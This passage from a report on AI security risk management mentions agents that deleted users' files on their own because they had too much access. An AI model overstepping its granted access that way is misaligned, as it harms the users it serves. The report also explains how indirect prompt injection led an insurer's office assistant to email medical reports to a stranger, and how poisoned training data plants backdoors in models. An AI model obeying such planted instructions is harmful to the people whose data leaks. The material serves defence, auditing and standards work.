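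A signed model may also contain a backdoor its developer doesn't know about. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poison was in the web text and every later training step was clean. A supplier in that position would sign the model in good faith and list its datasets accurately. Those records would help investigators trace the poison later, but until then only testing the model and limiting its actions would help.

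### Indicators of compromise

An indicator of compromise is evidence that an attacker may control a system or file. Many indicators for AI packages and model files are the same as those for other malware. Krawczyk and colleagues list the checksums of malicious model files, the names of the Hugging Face repositories that held them, and an internet address linked to them. To check for the October attack on LiteLLM, the insurer could search its machines for version 1.107.0 and a file called cook.pth, and its network logs for connections to the attackers' domain.

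A checksum identifies only an exact copy. If an attacker changes one of a model's billions of weights, the model behaves as before but its checksum is completely different. Similarity hashing gives similar files similar codes. With 128-bit codes, two unrelated models would differ in about 64 bits, so a difference of only five would suggest that one is an altered copy of the other. Krawczyk and colleagues propose computing such codes from a model's weights or design, or from a dataset's contents, but these methods still need to be developed and tested for AI files.

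Some indicators would be specific to AI, such as a training script that nobody admits to changing, or a group of weights unlike those in the previous version. Investigators can also search a dataset for a rare string that recurs in hundreds of unrelated documents. This search could find the gibberish documents of the 2025 experiment, but it would probably miss the poison of Hu and colleagues, which consisted of varied, ordinary-looking technical documents about ordinary file paths. The fraudster's garage would be just as hard to spot, because each of its small claims was genuine and the only sign would be that the model's scores fell whenever the garage's name appeared.

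## Extending a framework with profiles and control overlays

A company that already runs its security by a framework can keep that framework when it installs a language model, and work out what AI changes for each outcome or control. Often nothing changes. The server that holds the fraud-scoring model needs a locked room and a fire alarm like any other server. In other cases the outcome stays the same but takes more work. The insurer's software inventory (ID.AM-02) used to list programs and their versions, but for the office assistant it should also list the rented model, the connectors, the access keys and the permissions of each tool.

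NIST is writing two kinds of document to extend its existing frameworks. A profile ranks and explains the CSF's outcomes for one setting, which helps a company set priorities. A control overlay is more detailed and adapts the safeguards in SP 800-53. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay developers can select controls from the catalogue, alter them, add guidance for a particular kind of system and set values that the catalogue leaves open.

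For example, the draft profile covers least privilege in subcategory PR.AA-05, which it gives the highest priority for securing AI systems, and notes that these systems need their own set of permissions. The draft overlay for predictive systems expands control AC-6 to specify which accounts to restrict, such as the one that runs the training software. The insurer's managers could use the profile to set the year's budget, and its administrators could use the overlay to configure the accounts.

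Both projects are unfinished. Megas and colleagues published the profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST has since renamed it, and the project's website, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" in late 2026. NIST had listed no full draft of any overlay by 20 October 2026.

### Three focus areas and 106 subcategories

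The profile's three focus areas are Secure, Defend and Thwart. At the insurer, Secure covers the office assistant, the fraud-scoring model and the triage agent, along with their data and suppliers. The triage agent also falls under Defend because it does security work. Thwart deals with attackers who use AI, so it would apply even if the insurer had no AI of its own. A criminal could still clone a manager's voice and phone the claims department to demand an urgent payment.

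Six tables, one for each CSF function, cover all 106 subcategories. Each subcategory has a priority from 1 to 3 under each focus area, with references for further reading and notes on what AI changes. A company should normally address priority 1 outcomes first and priority 2 outcomes next. Priority 3 outcomes are called "foundational", and Megas and colleagues consider them less urgent but warn against treating them as unimportant. The priorities do not reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve.

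The following table counts the subcategories with priority 1.

| CSF function | Subcategories | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 106 | 23 | 28 | 24 |

48 subcategories have priority 1 under at least one focus area, but only six have it under all three. Three of these belong to risk assessment: recording vulnerabilities, recording threats, and estimating likelihoods and impacts. The other three are security training for all staff, keeping logs, and finding the root cause of an incident. A company with little money for AI security could reasonably begin with these six, because the work counts towards every focus area.

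### Where AI changes an outcome and where it does not

The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" marks entries where Megas and colleagues found nothing specific to AI. Under Secure, 57 of the 106 subcategories have this entry. One is PR.DS-02, which covers protecting data as it crosses a network. The encryption that protects the insurer's web forms will protect a prompt just as well. The insurer can use these entries to see where it does not need a new project.

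An outcome can be urgent even when the methods for achieving it are familiar. Monitoring the risks from a supplier throughout the contract (GV.SC-07) has priority 1 under Secure, although Megas and colleagues regard the method as largely the same with or without AI.

In other entries, AI changes what a company has to do. An entry under Govern (GV.RR-02) reads: "A human is assigned responsibility for the actions of an AI system." If the triage agent wrongly cuts off a director's laptop, someone at the insurer has to answer for it, and that person should know in advance that they are responsible.

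Under Identify, Megas and colleagues recommend sorting network traffic by whether it comes from staff, ordinary automated programs, the company's AI systems, or outside (ID.AM-03). An analyst who sees an odd connection can then tell whether a person or an AI system made it. Under Detect, they write that "new monitoring is needed to track actions taken by AI" (DE.CM-09), because some AI systems can alter data and run code they have written. For the office assistant, this means monitoring what goes into the prompt and the model's tool requests.

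The Respond entry on containing incidents (RS.MI-01) keeps the usual methods but stresses that AI-initiated incidents can move at "faster-than-human speeds". If the office assistant leaked one document a second, it would leak 600 in the ten minutes an analyst spent reading the alert. The insurer therefore needs an automatic limit on outgoing messages as well as a person on call.

Under the Recover function, the effort needed depends on the attack (RC.RP-01). In simple cases, staff restore data from a backup, update software or change passwords. In harder ones, they return to an older version of the system. The worst cases may require "completely retraining the model".

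The notes under Defend cover what AI could do for a security team and how it could fail. One of them (GV.SC-01) describes a detector that keeps learning from daily network traffic. An attacker could repeatedly set off the same alarm without doing any damage, until the model learned to treat the behaviour as harmless. The suggested remedies are to stop the model learning from live traffic or to check the data before it is used for training.

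### Which records to keep

In the hail example, the mail log showed only a message from the claims handler's account, so an investigator might have suspected the handler of sending out the medical reports. Megas and colleagues recommend giving each AI system its own traceable identity (PR.AA-01). The log would then show that the assistant had sent the message on the handler's behalf.

The investigator would still need to know why. The profile's entries on logs, configuration and incident data (PR.PS-04, PR.PS-01 and RS.AN-07) suggest these records for the assistant:

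| Record | What it would reveal in the hail example |
|---|---|
| The handler's request and every document added to the prompt | The handler asked only for a summary, and the stranger's email was in the prompt |
| The model version, standing instructions and settings in use | Whether a recent change had made the assistant easier to mislead |
| Each tool request and its result | Which reports went out, when and to whom |
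| Each filter's score, threshold and decision | Whether the email narrowly passed the filter or looked entirely harmless to it |

The record has to include the model that answered, which may not be the one in the contract. A customer can record this only if the supplier reports it, so the insurer should ask for that reporting in the contract.

The model's output is partly random, so investigators cannot rely on replaying the attack. The log has to preserve what the model produced during the attack.

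For the fraud-scoring model, the useful records are the version of the training data, the training date and settings, and the model version that produced each score. If the insurer later found that one version had been trained on planted claims, it could list every payment approved using that version's scores.

These logs would contain medical details, which would make them another target for attackers. Megas and colleagues advise protecting logs from tampering and handling them in line with privacy obligations. The insurer could keep full prompts for 90 days and only document identifiers and checksums after that, but the text would then be unavailable to any later investigation.

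### Withdrawing a model

Participants in an April 2025 workshop wanted incident plans that distinguish attacks on AI models from other incidents, according to NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*. The draft profile includes a short version of such a plan under ID.IM-04, in which staff reduce the model's access to data, tools or networks, find the problem in the logs, and restore a stable version.

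Staff would first disable the office assistant's mail tool and automatic image loading. Employees would have to write their own messages for a while but could still get summaries. If nobody yet knew how the data had left, switching off the whole assistant would be safer. Staff should also cancel its connectors' access keys and delete the stranger's email from every mailbox so that the search software can't add it to a later prompt.

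The fraud-scoring model is harder to withdraw because the claims software waits for its score. If 500 claims arrive each day and investigators can check only 100, the queue grows by 400 claims each day the model is offline. The insurer needs a fallback ready, such as a fixed rule that pays small claims from long-standing customers and holds the rest.

Megas and colleagues suggest defining triggers in advance for rolling back an AI component (RS.MA-05). For the office assistant, one trigger might be a single confirmed case of it emailing medical data to an address outside the claim file. The night shift could then disable the mail tool without waking a manager.

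The insurer rents the assistant's model, so its incident response plan needs a contact at the supplier (RS.MA-01). Only the supplier can change the model or see whether other customers have had the same attack.

### Returning to a known good version

After an attack on ordinary software, staff usually restore the most recent clean backup, but with a poisoned model they first have to find out when the poisoning began.

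Suppose the insurer released new versions of its fraud-scoring model in January, April and July. The fraudster with the repair garage started filing small genuine claims in February, and the insurer discovered the scheme in August. The April and July versions were both trained on those claims, so the last known good version is January's. Restoring it removes the backdoor, but the January model was not trained on fraud methods that appeared later. It is only a stopgap until the insurer removes the garage's claims from the training data and trains a new version.

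This works only if the insurer kept the right backups. Megas and colleagues list validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files (PR.DS-11). An insurer that had saved the weights but not the data could restore January's model but couldn't retrain it on that data. Staff should also test the backups for poisoning and for drift, the loss of accuracy as real-world data comes to differ from the training data (RC.RP-03). Before declaring a defensive system such as the triage agent back to normal, they should check its accuracy and false positive rate (RC.RP-05). The same check makes sense for the fraud-scoring model.

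Returning to an older version would help the office assistant much less. The hail email did not change the assistant's model, and an earlier version would probably have followed the email too. Megas and colleagues acknowledge under PR.IR-03 that creating a resistant model can be difficult if earlier versions have the same weakness. The supplier may also have retired the old version.

A known good state for the assistant therefore consists of the parts the insurer controls: approved instructions, connectors and permissions, and a document store without the hostile email. Before turning the mail tool back on, staff could run the email through the restored system 59 times. If the attack works on 5% of attempts, this gives them a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. They would need to test a reworded email separately.

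### The SP 800-53 overlays

NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. A company can combine them. The insurer would use the predictive overlay for its fraud-scoring model and the single-agent overlay for the triage agent. The office assistant would need the generative and single-agent overlays because it writes text and can send email.

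So far only the predictive overlay exists in any detail, as an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for discussion in January. The outline is written for companies that already have the "moderate" baseline in place, which is NIST's standard set of controls for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. The overlay therefore needs to cover only what AI adds, and a small company without that baseline could not use the overlay on its own.

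NIST chooses the controls by taking each attack in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning and looking for controls that would counter it. It identifies those that the company should already have and adapts the selected controls to two examples, a system that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. The screening system resembles the insurer's fraud-scoring model because, in both, outsiders who stand to gain from the result write the input, and the company retrains the model on the outcomes.

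The outline works through 11 controls and lists another 48 for possible inclusion. The table below gives five of the 11, with examples of how the insurer might apply them.

| Control | What NIST adds for predictive AI | Example for the fraud-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Consider separate accounts for training, running and monitoring the model, each limited to specific data and model files | The account that scores claims cannot change the training data |
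| CM-4, impact analyses | "Minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior", so the analysis also covers the model and its data | Staff test a new payment threshold on past claims before using it |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk | Staff scan the software libraries after each major change to the training process |
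| SC-7(10), prevention of data theft | Protect against people who extract information about the model or its training data by using the application | Customers see the decision but not the score |
| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Look for attempts to poison or evade the model, and alert staff | An alert goes off when 30 claims differ in only one field |

This advice is useful but creates few obligations. For all 11 controls, NIST adds to the discussion, the part of a catalogue entry that explains the control. It fills in a blank only for RA-5 and rewords no requirement. An assessor who found one account shared between training and scoring could cite the overlay's recommendation, but would still have to argue that the arrangement broke the original control. NIST's format allows changed requirements, so a later draft could be stricter.

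The guidance for predictive systems will not always suit the other overlays. For example, under control SI-3(8), NIST recommends checking inputs for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This makes sense for a claim form with fixed fields but would do little for the office assistant.

NIST intended to publish the first full drafts, those of a general volume and the predictive overlay, by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). Neither draft was on the project's website in October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

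### From prompt injection to audit evidence

Until the generative overlay exists, the insurer has to map the attack to the controls itself. The attack is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015 in NIST's taxonomy), and the harm is that the office assistant sends medical reports to a stranger.

One relevant outcome, PR.AA-05, calls for least privilege. The profile links it to 12 controls in SP 800-53, including AC-6. For the assistant, AC-6 limits access to the files its user needs for their current job, so a handler's leftover access to another department's injury files must be removed. An auditor would ask for the assistant's actual permissions on the day of the audit and the record of the last review. If the review had never removed any permissions, the auditor might ask how carefully the reviewers had checked them.

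Because the assistant still needs some medical reports for its work, the insurer has to cover other outcomes too:

| CSF outcome | SP 800-53 control | Safeguard for the office assistant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.DS-10: protect data in use | AC-4, information flow; SC-7, boundary protection | Medical data goes only to addresses in the claim file unless the handler approves; answers cannot load outside images | The settings, and a live test with a planted email |
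| PR.PS-04: keep logs | AU-2, AU-3 and AU-12, on what to log and how | A record of prompts, model versions and tool requests | Staff trace a sent message, chosen by the auditor, back to the documents in the prompt |
| DE.CM-09: monitor software and its data | SI-4, system monitoring | An alert when the assistant sends an attachment to a new address | A recent alert and the analyst's notes on it |
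| ID.IM-04: maintain incident response plans | IR-8, incident response plan | A procedure for disabling the mail tool | The plan, and the time staff took in the last exercise |
| RC.RP-05: verify restored systems | CP-10, recovery | Tests before the mail tool goes back on | The test results and the name of the person who approved the restart |

The live test is the most informative item. The auditor sends the handler an email that asks for an invented medical report, and the handler asks the assistant for a summary. If the assistant tries to send the report, the software should stop and ask for approval.

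The links between outcomes and controls come from a general NIST crosswalk that was not made for AI. It connects PR.DS-10 to 22 controls without indicating which ones help against prompt injection. AC-4 is a good choice because it can enforce a rule about recipients whatever the email says. The list also includes SI-10, input validation, for which an insurer might present an email filter as evidence. An auditor could accept it even though adaptive attackers have broken such filters. The generative overlay should save each company from having to choose among the 22 controls alone.

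### Criticisms of the profile

Megas and colleagues call setting priorities "a subjective exercise", based on observation and expert judgement. They publish no scoring method, and some of the results are hard to explain. For example, understanding legal and contractual duties (GV.OC-03) has priority 1 under Defend but only 3 under Secure. It is not obvious why these duties should matter more for an agent that sorts alerts than for a model that helps decide which claims to pay.

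The draft also seems to give too little priority to detection, response and recovery. Under Secure, 19 of the 74 subcategories in Govern, Identify and Protect have priority 1, compared with 4 of the 32 in Detect, Respond and Recover. Incident response plans have priority 3, although their entry contains some of the draft's most specific instructions for AI. Detecting and containing prompt injections deserves higher priority because no known defence stops all of them.

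NIST replies that the priorities are a starting point and each company may change them or use a different scheme. That is a fair reply for the insurer, which has a security team that could raise incident response to priority 1. It is less helpful to a small firm that turned to the profile because it had nobody to make such judgements.

Other criticisms came from a second workshop in January 2026. The main themes listed in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) include the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms and for resources that make the profile easier to use.

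The profile is hard to keep current because AI changes faster than NIST publishes. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) came out sixteen months after the April 2025 workshop it summarises. The draft profile also refers throughout to the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, which already has a successor in draft. The CSF outcomes, however, age slowly. A company will still need to limit permissions and keep logs when today's models are obsolete, and NIST can revise the profile's notes without changing the outcomes.

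Megas and colleagues chose not to define AI so that the profile wouldn't become outdated. The draft therefore covers search engines and hand-written expert systems as well as agents, and a warning about unpredictable output fits some of these much better than others. The glossary was still empty in December 2025. Participants had asked for a common vocabulary at the first workshop, and the later switch from "AI" to "SI" has made one harder to establish. The insurer can avoid some confusion by recording which of its systems each entry applies to.

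The draft is also awkward to use. Its tables fill 72 pages, and some sentences recur. One about how AI can translate technical data into business language appears in four entries with small variations. NIST asked reviewers whether they would prefer a spreadsheet or separate tables for each focus area, and held an online session about usability on 12 May 2026. A spreadsheet would solve much of the problem, because the insurer could filter it for Secure and priority 1 and get a list of 23 outcomes to check against its existing programme.

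## Other standards, legal duties and the case for a separate AI framework

NIST's profile and overlays add AI to frameworks that companies already use. Other organisations have written standards for AI alone, and some security specialists argue that AI needs a framework of its own. The insurer also has to know which of these documents are binding on it.

### The main alternatives

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a management system standard for AI. It works like ISO/IEC 27001 but covers the governance of AI as a whole, not only its security. ISO/IEC 27090 (2026), published on 14 October, is more specialised and gives advice on attacks against AI systems.

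The European standards body ETSI sets minimum requirements in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, publishes a catalogue of controls, which Bregkou describes in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) gives design advice. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, ranks the ten most serious risks for language models in *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). It has a separate list for agents, as CyberSaint explains in *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

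| Document | Purpose | Who has to follow it | How far anyone can check it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Routines for managing AI | Companies that want the certificate | An outside body audits the routines | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on recognising and countering attacks | Nobody | It offers guidance, so there is little to certify | First edition, October 2026 |
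| ETSI EN 304 223 | Minimum security requirements from design to disposal | Companies that claim to conform or promise it in a contract | An assessor can go through the requirements one by one | European Standard since December 2025 |
| UK Code of Practice | The same subject, in an earlier form | Nobody | A company can check itself | January 2025; the government plans to align it with ETSI's standard |
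| AI Controls Matrix | Controls for cloud and AI systems | Companies that want a place in CSA's registry | Self-assessment or an outside audit, with 320 questions | Version 1.1, June 2026 |
| SAIF | Design advice | Nobody | No certificate | First published in 2023 |
| OWASP lists | Ranked risks for language models and for agents | Nobody | A tester can try the attacks | August 2026 and December 2025 |

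Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee that a company's systems are secure. A company with good management processes may still run an AI assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

CSA's matrix is more specific. It contains 247 control objectives, and CSA has checked how far other documents cover each of them. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145, partly covers 97 and misses five. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to governing AI risks, and its supplement on generative AI together fully cover only 18 and miss 110. As Bregkou explains, NIST left matters such as data centres and encryption keys to other documents, including SP 800-53. Low coverage can therefore mean that a document has a narrower purpose.

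EN 304 223 is the most useful of these documents for deciding who does what. It has 13 principles and divides most duties among developers (who create or adapt a system), operators (who deploy it) and data custodians (who control the data). The insurer is the operator of its office assistant, and both developer and operator of its fraud-scoring model. If the assistant's supplier finds a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the insurer, which must then tell its staff. The insurer must also repeat evaluations of any released model it intends to use, and warn staff before updating one.

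Some of ETSI's requirements are hard to check. Companies must design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", yet ETSI accepts that "a higher level of risk will remain" after they have applied controls. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so two assessors could disagree about whether an assistant that resists 99% of planted emails complies. Assessors can judge permissions more easily, because the standard allows an AI system only the access to other systems that its function requires. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI was still developing an assessment method in January 2026.

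ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary from a consultancy, criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and dishonest insiders. It also questions the emphasis on detection, since some controls work against attacks that nobody has noticed. A rule that blocks unknown recipients, for example, would have stopped the hail email without anyone having to recognise it as hostile.

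In *STRIDE-AI*, which proposes a method for assessing AI systems, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) object that SAIF is tied to Google's own infrastructure. That seems too harsh, because Google's central advice is to extend existing security foundations, which any company can do.

### From a vulnerability to a control

A company that follows several of these documents needs to know which entries deal with the same problem. A crosswalk links those entries. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An earlier release covered 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. Guilherme Junior explains in *GenAI Security Crosswalk* that each file in the crosswalk shows which controls in one framework address the vulnerabilities on one list.

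A similar table from the research organisation RAND links prompt injection to a measure that calls for continuous monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs. The link records a judgement that this monitoring can help. The insurer can see from it that its existing monitoring is relevant, and an auditor can see where to look for evidence. The link does not show that anyone monitors the office assistant, looks for the right signs or catches many attacks.

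In the hail example, both the stranger's email and the outgoing message looked routine, so monitoring for strange text or very large transfers would probably have raised no alarm. The insurer could still have truthfully told its auditor that the control was in place. An alert for attachments sent to new addresses would have been more likely to catch the outgoing message.

A control may also work only some of the time. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran 50 hostile prompts, three times each, against a chatbot that read customer emails. After they removed markup from retrieved documents and put labels around the emails, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 75% to 10%. If each hostile email had an independent 10% chance, an attacker who sent ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The test used a small model and fixed prompts, so an attacker who adapted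 would probably do better.

Crosswalks also go out of date. RAND's table uses codes from an older OWASP list, in which LLM04 was denial of service and LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 ranking puts disclosure second and supply-chain risks fourth. An auditor who looked up LLM04 in the new list would therefore check supply-chain risks instead of denial of service.

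A new control mapping often can't be checked against an authoritative one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns about this because companies now use language models to produce mappings in minutes, with a plausible reason for every link.

The earlier OWASP release could calculate a company's coverage as soon as a user selected the frameworks the company follows. This score shows which risks have a linked control, but gives little information about the company's actual systems unless somebody adds test results. The release also included 25 sets of tests that engineers can run, and those results would be much better audit evidence.

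### Legal duties

Unlike the standards, the EU AI Act is binding, but its security requirements in Article 15 apply only to high-risk AI systems. The Act defines these mainly by their use, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires them to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

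The article covers attacks that exploit what a model has learned. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that a system must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, its security measures should address poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. An attacker who uses prompt injection to redirect an assistant is also altering the system's use and outputs, although that list does not include prompt injection. Under a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also consider the underlying computer infrastructure, so ordinary security remains part of the duty.

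The EU AI Act does not specify what counts as "appropriate", and companies will need standards and measurements to apply the term. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and try to connect its legal terms with machine-learning research.

No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was to give companies access to the necessary standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

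EN 304 223 may help companies prepare, but conforming to it does not prove compliance with the Act. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions and says that the standards that will underpin the Act are the responsibility of a committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

Even if the insurer sold policies in the EU, Article 15 would probably not apply to its three systems. The Act's insurance category concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but this company sells motor and home insurance and uses its model to detect fraud. Its customers could still demand similar protection by contract.

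In the United States, Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 extended existing cybersecurity processes to AI. It required the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include AI vulnerabilities and compromises in their vulnerability management by 1 November 2025, including by tracking and reporting incidents and sharing indicators of compromise. The order binds government agencies and places no direct duty on a private insurer.

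### The argument for a separate framework

The argument that extension cannot work has four steps:

1. Existing controls assume that a system can keep instructions apart from data.
2. They assume that a system's version determines its behaviour.
3. They assume that a supplier can patch a flaw.
4. AI breaks these assumptions, so extending an existing framework to AI fails.

Language models mix instructions with data. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, attributes prompt injection to a conscious choice of functionality over security, and concludes that companies can have only statistical assurance against it. This undermines controls that depend on recognising hostile text, such as input validation, but not limits on access, such as a rule about who may receive medical reports.

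The assumption about versions is also weak, because a model's answers vary and its supplier may replace it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz add that secure code does not guarantee a secure model if the training data has been poisoned. These problems affect periodic audits most, because the insurer's auditor might test the assistant in March and the supplier might replace the model in April. ETSI (2026) announced a specification for continuous assessment, arguing that "traditional point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. But the CSF already includes continuous monitoring, and the insurer can repeat its tests whenever the supplier announces a new model.

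Patches are also less reliable for learned behaviour. EN 304 223 reflects this by requiring security updates only "where possible", and it requires contingency plans where developers cannot provide them. Companies already face this problem with old machines that no longer receive updates. They restrict access to these machines, separate them from other systems and monitor them more closely.

The argument therefore shows that some controls work badly for AI. Extension would fail only if the framework as a whole depended on those controls, and the argument does not show that it does. According to NIST's draft profile, more than half of the CSF's outcomes need nothing specific to AI.

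Standards written for AI also rely on existing ones. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, does not cover 104 of the 247 objectives in CSA's matrix. Bregkou reports that 97 of these concern matters such as physical security, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. CSA built the matrix on its older catalogue for cloud services, adding a domain on model security with 13 controls and some AI-specific controls in other domains.

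Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) make a different case for a separate framework in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They argue that MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the problem, and propose a single classification with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, as well as 25 categories of harmful content. One attack can fall under both parts of this classification, for instance when a prompt injection gets round a content filter and also steals data. If different teams handle harmful content and data theft, neither may see the whole attack.

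In their comparison, Cisco's framework gets full marks in all seven areas and no other framework gets full marks in more than one, but Cisco's own researchers chose the areas and awarded the marks. A fuller list of attacks would help the insurer decide what to test. The insurer would still need access rules, logs and recovery plans, and its existing programme already has a place for those.

### What the incidents show

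Defenders of extension reply that most failures still involve identity, permissions or suppliers. The LiteLLM attack of October 2026, for example, relied on a leaked key and stolen tokens, not on misleading a model, and existing frameworks already cover the handling of keys and suppliers. Cheah also mentions OpenClaw, an agent system that has worried security specialists because agents with too much access deleted users' files on their own.

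EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, supports the case for a separate AI framework. A review of the employee's access rights might have found nothing wrong, and an auditor of conventional software would not have thought to test whether an email could change what the assistant wrote. But a stricter rule on outgoing connections would have blocked the leak.

Larger collections of incidents do not settle the question. For its 2026 list, OWASP compared expert votes with records of real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) puts the number of incidents at 7,714 and reports that the top-ranked risk, prompt injection, almost missed the list. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), says the votes and the incident records matched most clearly on excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more freedom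 to act than is safe. Excessive agency is third on the list, and companies can reduce it with ordinary limits on permissions.

This favours extending existing frameworks, but incident records probably undercount prompt injection. Without a record of the AI assistant's prompts, investigators might attribute a leak to staff error. Many incidents also involve both an injection and excessive permissions, so a database that records only one cause per incident will miss the other.

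### The costs of each choice

With a separate framework, the insurer would have to prove many things twice. For example, its administrator would show the assistant's permissions to one auditor under ISO/IEC 27001 and to another under EN 304 223, using almost the same evidence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* reports that participants in a discussion of the UK code wanted to align it with international standards for this reason.

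Divided responsibility could do more damage. If an AI team managed the assistant's instructions and filters under one framework while the SOC monitored outgoing mail under another, each team might assume that the other's controls would catch medical reports going to a stranger. Neither team would then have stopped the hail attack.

Extending an existing framework to AI can hide new problems. Staff may list an AI assistant in the software inventory without its model version, or an auditor may accept an email filter as sufficient protection. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) finds that many of its widely used general safeguards apply directly to AI systems. But its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* warns that companies must reinterpret the safeguards for risks such as prompt injection, poisoned document stores and the supplier's model updates.

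The insurer can reduce these blind spots without setting up a second programme. It could choose its tests from the OWASP lists, use ISO/IEC 27090 to explain the attacks to its auditors and copy ETSI's division of duties into its contract with the model supplier. One named person should remain responsible for each AI system, including its permissions and outgoing messages. A young company that develops models and has no security programme to extend has a better reason to begin with EN 304 223, since many of the standard's requirements apply to developers. It would still need a general framework for its offices, laptops and staff.

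## Assessing the security risk of an AI system

A risk assessment estimates how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, so a company can decide what to spend on preventing the attack. The insurer's assessors first list its AI systems and map where data enters and leaves each one. They then list the threats, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and choose a treatment. Finally, they record the risk that remains and the events that would require a new assessment.

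### Inventory and trust boundaries

The insurer knows about three AI systems, but its staff may use others. A claims handler could paste a medical report into a public chatbot to get a summary, or a supplier could add an AI feature to software the insurer bought years ago. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that unapproved and undocumented use makes it hard to trace AI's part in a loss.

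To find these systems, the security team can search network logs for connections to AI services and check which outside apps staff have linked to their work accounts. It can also ask staff directly and promise not to punish them for answering. The team may not have heard about every agent. Hinton (2026), *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*, describes a survey of 501 IT and security leaders at US companies, in which security teams led the approval of agents at only 6% of the companies that used them.

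Each inventory entry should record an owner, the model and its version, the data it reads, and its tools and permissions. OWASP lists the lack of a complete tool inventory as a risk of AI agents, because a company cannot restrict a tool it does not know about.

The assessors then draw how data moves through each system and mark the trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. A stranger's email crosses one boundary when it enters the mailbox and another when the search software adds it to the office assistant's prompt. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz recommend tagging some boundaries as "probabilistic". The boundary at the prompt is probabilistic because the model's response to a hostile instruction varies, whereas a fixed check on recipients at the mail tool is not.

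### Adapting STRIDE to models

Threat modelling is a systematic search for what could go wrong at each boundary. In STRIDE, a common method for conventional software, each of the six letters stands for a kind of threat. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz gave each letter a new meaning for AI in their version, STRIDE-AI.

| Letter | Usual meaning | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
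| S | Spoofing: posing as someone else | A fake service poses as a trusted model | A free "claims summary" website keeps the medical reports that staff paste in |
| T | Tampering: changing data or code | Poisoning the training data or model | A fraudster's small honest claims teach the fraud model to trust a garage |
| R | Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | Nobody can trace an output to its source | Without prompt logs, investigators cannot tell which email caused a leak |
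| I | Information disclosure | Recovering training data through queries | Repeated queries reveal details of past claims |
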